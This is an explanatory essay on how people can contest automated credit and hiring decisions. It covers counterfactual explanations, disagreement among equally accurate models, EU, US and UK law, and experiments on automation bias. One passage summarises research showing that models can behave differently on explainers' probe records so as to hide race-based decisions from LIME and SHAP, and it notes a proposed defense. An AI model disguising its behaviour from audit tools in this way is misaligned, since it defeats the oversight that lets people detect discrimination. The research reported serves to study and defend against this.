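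The philosophical basis is the principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that a bank with perfect probability estimates makes no more wrong decisions on average when it considers more evidence. The proof works when the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repaying, but the result can fail at other thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 80% and 200 applicants look alike, each with an 85% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 30 default. New evidence then splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank now approves the first group, 5 of whom default, and refuses the second, 75 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 80 wrong decisions instead of 30.

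The cost of the mistakes to the bank does fall. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as losing a good borrower, and at that ratio the total cost drops from 120 to 95. So the bank has a reason to consider new evidence, but its applicants as a group may be worse off.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes job contracts, so the surgeon must persuade a person that the contract raises her chance of repaying above the threshold. They usually end up negotiating. Some people who would repay have no such evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who will repay only because she is going to win the lottery.

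### Seven models out of twenty

The remaining kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Different choices would have produced a different model that performs about as well. Researchers call a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that there is equal reason to believe every model in the set.

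Suppose a bank trains 20 such models. Seven approve an applicant and 13 refuse her, including the one the bank uses. If the correct decision is to approve her, 13 of the 20 models are wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse her, seven are wrong. Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. In general, provided her features are accurate,

$$P(\text{a randomly drawn model is wrong about her}) \ge \min(\text{share approving},\ \text{share refusing}).$$

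The 35% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decided. The bank's model has already refused her, so the bound doesn't mean there is at least a 35% chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the seven models that approve her are wrong and the bank's model is right. If approval is correct, the bank's model is wrong. The split is seven to 13 in both cases, so she can't use it to show which decision is correct. If the models are usually right about people like her, the majority of 13 even counts against her.

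Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal right either. Twenty pneumonia models trained on the same hospital records would probably all rate asthmatics as low-risk, because none of them would have data on intensive care. The 35% figure is also rough. With only 20 models, the share that would approve her in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The bank also has to draw the models at random, without regard to her file, because otherwise it could pick 20 that all refuse her.

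The split does show that the refusal may have depended on something like a random seed, which is no reason to refuse anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this a basis for contesting the decision unless the bank has good grounds to prefer its own model. The split seems better suited to starting a review than to deciding one. A reviewer could look at the 20 scores. If they range from 0.78 to 0.82 around a threshold of 0.80, every model scores her as a borderline case. If they range from 0.40 to 0.95, the models score her very differently, and a person should probably look at her file.

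### Enough evidence to open a review

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. By that standard, disagreement among models or a strange counterfactual might be sufficient. Their main worry is that the applicant may never receive the explanation she needs, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. They also call this the "Rashomon problem", but they mean many explanations of one model, not many models.

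In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. A method that reports only the smallest change might report only the year of experience. But there is no obvious scale for comparing a year of work with a change of race, and Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the method ranks it as a larger change.

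Checking forbidden attributes one at a time can also miss discrimination. They describe a candidate who is refused an interview and for whom neither "if you were white" nor "if you were a man" would change the result, but "if you were a white man" would. With the rest of her file unchanged, the model decides as follows:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Not white | No interview (the candidate) | No interview |
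| White | No interview | Interview |

This is a feature interaction, and the candidate can find it only by changing both attributes together. For $n$ attributes there are $2^n-1$ combinations to test, because each attribute can either change or stay the same, excluding the case where nothing changes. Two attributes require three tests, five require 31, and the nine grounds in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act require 511. Attributes with several possible values, such as religion, add more.

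A computer can usually run 511 tests quickly, but a person who has to pick a few may well miss the important one. The tests also depend on the model taking the attributes as inputs. If it has no input for race but uses ZIP codes that closely track race, changing the applicant's race doesn't change the decision, and no test shows a problem.

Even the right counterfactual may need support from other facts. Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skill service jobs who has bipolar disorder. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his disorder lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that the disorder had not affected his performance, but another applicant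 with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

A counterfactual can also direct someone to overruling evidence. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation says that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason doesn't apply to him. This is a good argument for reviewing the prediction, but not for reversing it outright. Thalassemia can itself cause anemia and fatigue, so the prediction might be correct even though the model has no data on his thalassemia.

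Huang and Grote conclude that applicants should choose the counterfactuals themselves and have several attempts. Behm could then test whether his personality score or his race made the difference, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a PhD. The institution would have less control over which facts come out, and applicants could use what only they know about their lives.

But people don't always know which of those things matter. Similarly, a patient with an unexplained headache may not think of a cause until a doctor asks the right questions. The two philosophers therefore propose case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who would help applicants choose their queries and interpret the answers. They also suggest that institutions publish a summary of the features that matter most to the model on average, so applicants have somewhere to start.

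Privacy limits how many times an applicant can query a model. Someone who can query it freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information from its answers, and protections against this are effective only if the number of queries is small. So an applicant with ten queries and 511 combinations to check has to decide whether to test her most plausible suspicions first or spread her queries over different kinds of features.

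The scheme also requires paying case workers, may expose trade secrets, and may let people who learn how a model works adjust their applications to suit it. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged are better placed to do this. They don't say what level of these drawbacks would be acceptable. But they point out that the alternatives critics prefer, such as having independent bodies certify that models are safe, give individuals no means of their own to challenge a decision.

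### Explanations that the institution chooses

An institution that expects a challenge has reason to supply explanations that make its decision look good. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that such explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, runs the model on artificial variations of a person's record, as LIME does. A model can behave differently on these artificial records than it does on real people's. The researchers used this difference to disguise models that decided purely by race or gender. On records of Florida defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test case, although the disguised model made exactly the same decisions as the openly race-based one.

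The disguise worked less well on SHAP. It removed race from first place in 84% of the Florida test cases when it used one decoy feature, and in 67% when it used two. The disguised models also matched the originals less closely, making the same decision in 91% of cases in the Florida data. The experiment shows that this kind of disguise is possible, but it isn't evidence that any bank has used one. It also used an extreme form of discrimination that a simple table of real decisions by race would have exposed. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against these attacks.

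Standard explanation methods leave an institution so much choice that it doesn't need to build a deceptive model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the institution can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model, and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.

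In the invented lender example, SHAP's explanation of the score of a seasonal worker with long tenure depends heavily on the reference data. When SHAP compares her with all applicants, her tenure counts very slightly in her favor. When it compares her only with other seasonal workers, her tenure accounts for the whole 0.1 by which her score falls below their average of 0.4. Both calculations are correct and the lender decides which one she sees, but only the second would alert her to the broken rule.

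The explanation can depend on the choice of model even when the decision stays the same. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could still explain the same prediction quite differently for each. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this problem from the question of which explanation method to trust for a given model. A bank that used the best possible method would still get different explanations from equally accurate models.

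Experts have trouble with conflicting explanations even when nobody is trying to mislead them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, participants gave responses in which they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the disagreement 86% of the time.

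One reply is that many of these disagreements are not real. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods can meaningfully disagree only if they calculate the same quantity. Its proposed checklist starts by confirming that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods treat interactions and correlated features, then looks for groups of similar cases in which the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training.

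These replies are useful to a developer who wants to understand a model, but less useful to an applicant, because the institution still chooses which quantity to calculate. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that different methods measure different things, and answer that this is their point. Training a model so that several methods agree doesn't solve the problem either, since they might all agree on an explanation that leaves out the broken rule. A better safeguard would be to fix the method and the reference data before anyone applies, or to let the applicant choose them.

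The choice of which explanation to give also affects how strong that explanation is as evidence. If a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her had she been ten years younger, she can take this seriously, because the bank had every reason not to mention it. If the bank tells her only that she needed a higher income, she still doesn't know whether her age mattered too.

Bordt and colleagues go further and conclude that an outside examiner who can check an explanation no longer needs it. Even checking that the explanation matches the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can choose her own test cases and compare how the model treats different groups. She could also run all 511 combinations for an applicant, which would avoid giving every applicant unlimited access. Reading the source code would allow more powerful tests, but it would not show which explanation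 is correct, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision.

The argument is strongest against explanations that assign weights to features, since there is no agreed way to verify those weights. An examiner can verify a counterfactual by running the model once, and a counterfactual like Yaojun's can direct her to a fact she would not have thought to test. Bordt and colleagues themselves leave open how many of the law's requirements an examiner can assess through queries alone. An applicant can't run even the simplest of these tests unless the institution gives her or her representative access to the model.

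## What must an institution explain and review by law?

A refused applicant in the European Union can often demand her data, an explanation of how an automated system used it, and a review by a person. In the United States, an applicant refused credit can demand the specific reasons, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider.

### Europe's right to contest

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the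 decision. A law that authorizes such decisions, as one might for a benefit agency, must itself provide suitable safeguards.

Article 15 adds a right of access, which lets anyone ask an institution for the personal data it holds about her, whether or not it makes automated decisions. This may be the most useful right for Aisha, because it would let her see the incorrect debt-to-income ratio in her records and demand a correction. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

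Article 22 sets no standard for when a reviewer must overturn a decision. It also doesn't explicitly require that the reviewer be able to reverse the decision, although guidelines from European data protection authorities say the reviewer needs the authority and ability to do so. A bank could comply by having a qualified employee reconsider each contested refusal, even if she confirmed nearly all of them.

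The word "solely" creates another problem, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the applicant. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA could argue that it didn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision.

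The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank treats the score as one consideration among several. The ruling also doesn't give SCHUFA any power over the loan, so even if SCHUFA corrects a score, the applicant still needs the bank to reconsider.

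### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more. It had already given her information that included a score and a statement that certain sociodemographic data had been given "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that this information was not enough. But when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused, saying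 the company had complied, although the company had disclosed nothing more.

There were also clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue. According to the information she received, including the score, her credit standing was very good, but the operator had relied on profiling that treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of that score would therefore not have explained why the operator refused her.

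CK went to another Viennese court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

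The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her data. If the company scored her one way for the operator and another way for her, it must explain the difference. If she never received the profile it made for the operator, she can demand it under her general right of access.

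The Court suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient. Such an explanation tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. A company also cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its calculation is complex.

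This standard protects an applicant from receiving 50 pages of code, but a concise explanation can also omit the broken rule. The invented lender's formula fits on one line, and an expert would immediately see the interaction between tenure and seasonal work. A shorter explanation, "We considered how long you have held your job and what kind of work you do", would be true but almost useless. The lender could also correctly tell the ski instructor in her tenth winter that it would have approved her if she worked all year, but she needs to know that it would have approved her in her first winter. The judgment doesn't specify who chooses which data to vary in these comparisons.

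Trade secrets don't justify refusing outright to explain a decision. If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision was incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it excluded access whenever access would endanger a trade secret. Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered access to source code in a case about a public benefits program.

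The expert questioned how CK could know that an explanation was true. The Court's procedure for trade secrets partly addresses this, because an authority that sees the real calculation can compare it with the explanation. But this happens only after a dispute has reached the authority or a court. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment in 2025. The Court does not decide the dispute itself, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes, so the case went back to Vienna.

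### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

Member states seem to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the proposal, welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to drop the changes (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was delivering too little reform and described the file as moving to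 the European Parliament. The proposal has no legal effect until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, so institutions must still follow the existing Article 22.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation, and when it starts

Article 22 doesn't help someone whose case a loan officer genuinely considered, unless the score largely determined the outcome. The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an institution took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human made the final choice. The system must be listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, job applications and exams. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety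 or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

According to the official text, this right under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act began to apply in general. Another part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for any remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone.

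A bank could still resist a request. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which doesn't apply to them until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators would have listed the right among the delayed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

Article 111(2) gives the bank a better argument. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Read literally, this also exempts a bank's existing credit model from Article 86, possibly for as long as the bank makes no such changes. A recital extends the exemption to new copies of an old product, so a bank that bought an unchanged 2027 scoring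 system in 2029 might also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Neither the amended dates nor the recital explaining the delay mentions Article 86, so a court or official guidance will probably have to settle the dispute.

Even when Article 86 applies, it gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organizations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 gives no right to an explanation where the GDPR already does. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, has published an argument that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital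 Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, so an applicant who qualifies for an explanation under the GDPR still has that right.

Article 86 also gives no right to a review. An applicant who learns from the explanation that the bank broke the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and BEUC wants official guidelines to link explanations to complaints. It argues that institutions should provide the explanation without being asked and include enough detail to reveal a breach, such as a lack of human oversight. But several member states had yet to appoint authorities for some systems when the Omnibus passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

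### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning, and they still do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender may not leave out a principal reason merely because she would find it odd.

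The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. One method takes the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares her with applicants who only just passed. Both work well for a scorecard that gives each factor its own points, but when features interact, there is no obvious way to assign their joint effect to a single factor.

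The invented lender shows how much this matters. Its formula was $0.4 + 0.3J + 0.1S - 0.5JS$, where $J$ stands for long tenure and $S$ for seasonal work. The instructor in her tenth winter scores 0.235 below the average. To name a principal reason, the lender has to decide which factor the $-0.5$ belongs to:

| Where the lender puts the $-0.5$ | Tenure points against the average | Work-type points against the average | Main reason on the notice |
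|---|---|---|---|
| All on tenure | −0.325 | +0.09 | Length of employment |
| All on type of work | +0.15 | −0.385 | Temporary or irregular employment |
| Half on each | −0.0875 | −0.1475 | Temporary or irregular employment |

The score is the same in every row, and both reasons appear on Regulation B's sample form. In the second row, tenure counts in her favor. Only the first row gives her a hint that the lender has broken its own rule on tenure.

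Comparing her with people who only just passed doesn't settle which reason to report. In this model, those people are first-winter seasonal workers, who score 0.5 and differ from her only in tenure. Yet a lender that attributes the whole interaction to type of work would still report "temporary or irregular employment", although everyone in the comparison group does the same kind of work as her. A lender that tests which single change reverses the decision would find both reasons, because she would have got the loan with either short tenure or year-round work.

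A lender may also leave out whether a value was too high or too low. The commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the lender could write just "length of employment" in the instructor's notice. She would probably assume that the lender had her start date wrong. If she asked about it, she might find the real problem by accident.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that ticking the nearest item on the sample form is not enough if it isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not any circular remains in effect.

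Neither text gives the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. She can sue a lender that discriminated or failed to give proper reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute a mistake in her credit report with the credit bureau, which must investigate. That wouldn't help Aisha if her own bank had mistyped the ratio. When the government makes the decision, the Constitution requires due process, which Houston teachers invoked to challenge secret performance scores.

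### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must tell people about the system before using it. If a person asks, the business must also explain the system's logic, its output about that person and how the business used that output.

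People can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. This defines the reviewer's powers in more detail than Article 22 does. But California's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan, so the rule will often help a rejected tenant or job applicant more than it helps Aisha.

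Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, came closer to a full right to contest. After an adverse decision in areas such as lending, insurance or employment, the institution had to state the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature then postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes. Later legislation may have changed these requirements, so institutions and applicants would need to check the current law before relying on the 2024 wording.

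### The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the old article, a bank needed one of the three exceptions before it could make a significant decision by machine alone. It can now do so on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In most cases, a refused applicant can therefore no longer object that the bank should not have automated the decision.

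Her rights after the decision have changed less. The bank must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new text also defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every output without reading it. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

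British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU. It is therefore unsettled whether a British credit agency makes a "decision" when it calculates a score.

The regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Who may ask | What the institution must disclose | Who reviews | Can the reviewer reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
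| EU, GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision, including a decisive score | Her data, and the procedure and principles actually applied | A person at the institution, then the data protection authority or a court | Article 22 doesn't say; official guidelines say yes |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Anyone adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody under Article 86; she can complain to a market authority | No right to reversal |
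| US, credit refusals | Refused credit applicants | Specific principal reasons | Nobody at the lender; she can sue | A court can grant relief for a violation |
| California | People facing significant decisions without real human involvement | The logic, the output and how the business used it | A human reviewer, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Yes, in that appeal |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A person at the institution, then the regulator or a court | The articles don't say |

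### Does a right to contest need a right to explanation?

Before 2025, legal scholars disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in a recital, and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice derived the right largely from the right to contest a decision, reasoning that people can't fully use that right if they don't understand why the decision went against them.

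In a 2019 passage that BEUC quotes, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski similarly argued that what a person needs to see depends on the right they want to enforce. Someone with a right to correction needs to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the institution used.

In *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, Bayamlıoğlu (2018) proposes treating an automated decision as if an official had applied rules to facts, so that a person can challenge the rules. Suppose a health insurer notices that someone searches online for deep fryers, infers that she eats fried food, and raises her premium. She could dispute whether the searches support the inference, or accept the inference and dispute whether a higher health risk should mean a higher premium. For the second challenge, she needs to know what score triggers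 the increase and why the insurer chose it. She could not learn this from an analysis of the model's features. She also needs to know who else uses the result and who is responsible for each part of the decision.

He concedes that this may be impossible for deep learning models, which can combine many inputs into features with no recognizable meaning. He argues that an institution that can't meet these requirements may be acting unlawfully or unethically by using the system at all. The institution would then bear the consequences of using an opaque model. But his position would also rule out models whose decisions an applicant could still contest with a payslip.

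In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban treat contestation as a right that needs its own design. A legislature can specify detailed steps and deadlines or require only a fair process. It can also decide whether to give the person substantive rules to invoke.

The amount of explanation needed to challenge a decision therefore depends on the rule. To challenge a wrong debt-to-income ratio, Aisha needs her file and a reviewer, but not the model's logic. The instructor in her tenth winter has a correct file, so she has no reason to suspect that the lender broke a rule unless she sees its policy and some account of how tenure affected her score. If she is in the United States, Regulation B doesn't require the lender to reconsider her application even when her notice reveals the problem.

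## Do explanations and review help people notice errors?

An explanation or a right to review can help correct a wrong decision only if somebody notices the error. The applicant knows her own circumstances but sees only one decision. The official who applies the model's output sees many files, often quickly, and rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The reviewer on appeal may have more time and new evidence, but she usually knows what the model and her colleague decided. Most experiments on noticing errors put ordinary people in a position similar to the official's, so their results apply less directly to applicants and reviewers.

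### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a linear model, which adds up weighted features.

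In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also saw a model's prediction, which was the same for all four groups on every apartment but one. The researchers varied only how they presented the model to these groups. It used either two features or all eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its weights. A fifth group had no model.

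The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. A third bathroom is presumably worth less in a one-bedroom apartment than in a large one, but the model didn't include this feature interaction. People who could see the weights could see what caused the mistake, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's than the estimates of people who couldn't see the weights.

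The difference was small, about 0.19 standard deviations when converted from the published test statistics. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who couldn't see the weights would have departed further from the model about 55% of the time. The difference grew to 0.34 standard deviations when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't clearly differ in how closely they followed the model, although people who saw the weights made larger errors about its actual price.

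Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output, at least when it used only two features. But these participants didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. But participants also had to guess the model's output before seeing it. Those who knew the weights guessed well, and the high figure may have pulled up their own estimates. In a further experiment with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, by about 0.36 standard deviations. When a message in red warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference. In the published version,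 Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) still attribute the problem to information overload only tentatively.

Someone has to know which apartments need such a warning. The researchers knew because they had read the model's weights and seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency helped them when they studied the model in advance, but it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. This supports having an expert inspect a lender's formula before anyone uses it, but not printing the formula on every file a loan officer opens. However, loan officers might do better than these participants, who were laypeople working with simple linear models.

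### Explanations in words

A list of weights doesn't argue for an answer, but a language model can write a paragraph that does. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the law school admission test with different kinds of AI support:

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
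|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Language-model explanations did best on both measures, so they did more than make people trust the AI. But most of the benefit probably came from agreement with correct answers. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. People who see only its answer would agree with 50 of those 80 and correct between five and six of the 20 mistakes, which gives them about 56 right answers. With the written explanation they would get about 81, a large improvement but only about one more than if they copied the AI every time. More than half of the AI's mistakes would still go uncorrected.

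Perhaps these explanations helped when visible weights didn't because people could use them to check the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely make a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone, because explanations don't help people verify that an answer is correct. A question on the law school test contains nearly everything needed to verify the answer, and a written argument can direct the reader to the sentence that matters. But the price of an apartment depends on what buyers will pay, which an explanation of the model can't show.

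By this reasoning, explanations should expose some errors in lending more easily than others. If a language model cites a debt-to-income ratio of 46%, an official with the payslips and loan statements can recalculate it, but she has to take the time to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that explanations with links to sources reduced overreliance in some earlier experiments, although few participants inspected the evidence behind the links.

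The ski instructor in her tenth winter has a correct file, so recalculating a figure wouldn't help her. An official would see the same refusal, with much the same explanation, for every seasonal worker with long tenure, and might be reassured by the consistency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people were largely sensitive to the consistency of a language model's responses, but less sensitive to their correctness.

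### Reviewers who see the output first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when one's own judgment or obvious evidence would have led to a better answer. It especially threatens the right to human review, because a reviewer who defers to the model adds nothing to its decision.

One group in the apartment experiments had no model, so the experiments can show how seeing a model's output affected accuracy. On the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one. The gap was about 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, larger than the effect of seeing the model's weights on the three-bathroom apartment. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model made people more accurate. Unusual cases are probably more common among appeals, since applicants have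 reason to complain when a model has missed something about them. If so, the model's output may mislead reviewers on appeal more often than it misleads the officials who handle every file.

This kind of deference may not be specific to computers. In another experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told about 200 people that the predictions came from a human expert. These participants followed the predictions about as closely as people who thought a model had produced them. A loan officer's refusal could therefore sway a reviewer much as a model's score could, if the reviewer sees it before reading the file.

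An institution could ask the reviewer to decide before seeing the model's output. The same experiment, which had 1,000 participants, came close to testing this. People priced all twelve apartments before they learned that a model or an expert would be involved, then saw the predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as people who didn't. Pricing the apartments first may have helped them notice the unusual apartments.

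However, none of the four experiments randomly assigned people to decide first or to see the output first. The researchers inferred the benefit by comparing this experiment with the earlier ones, which differed in other ways. For example, participants practiced on ten apartments in the earlier experiments but only three in this one. The researchers did randomize who had a model, but the people without one never got to see a model's output and reconsider. The researchers suggest asking professionals for their own prediction first, but say this still needs to be tested.

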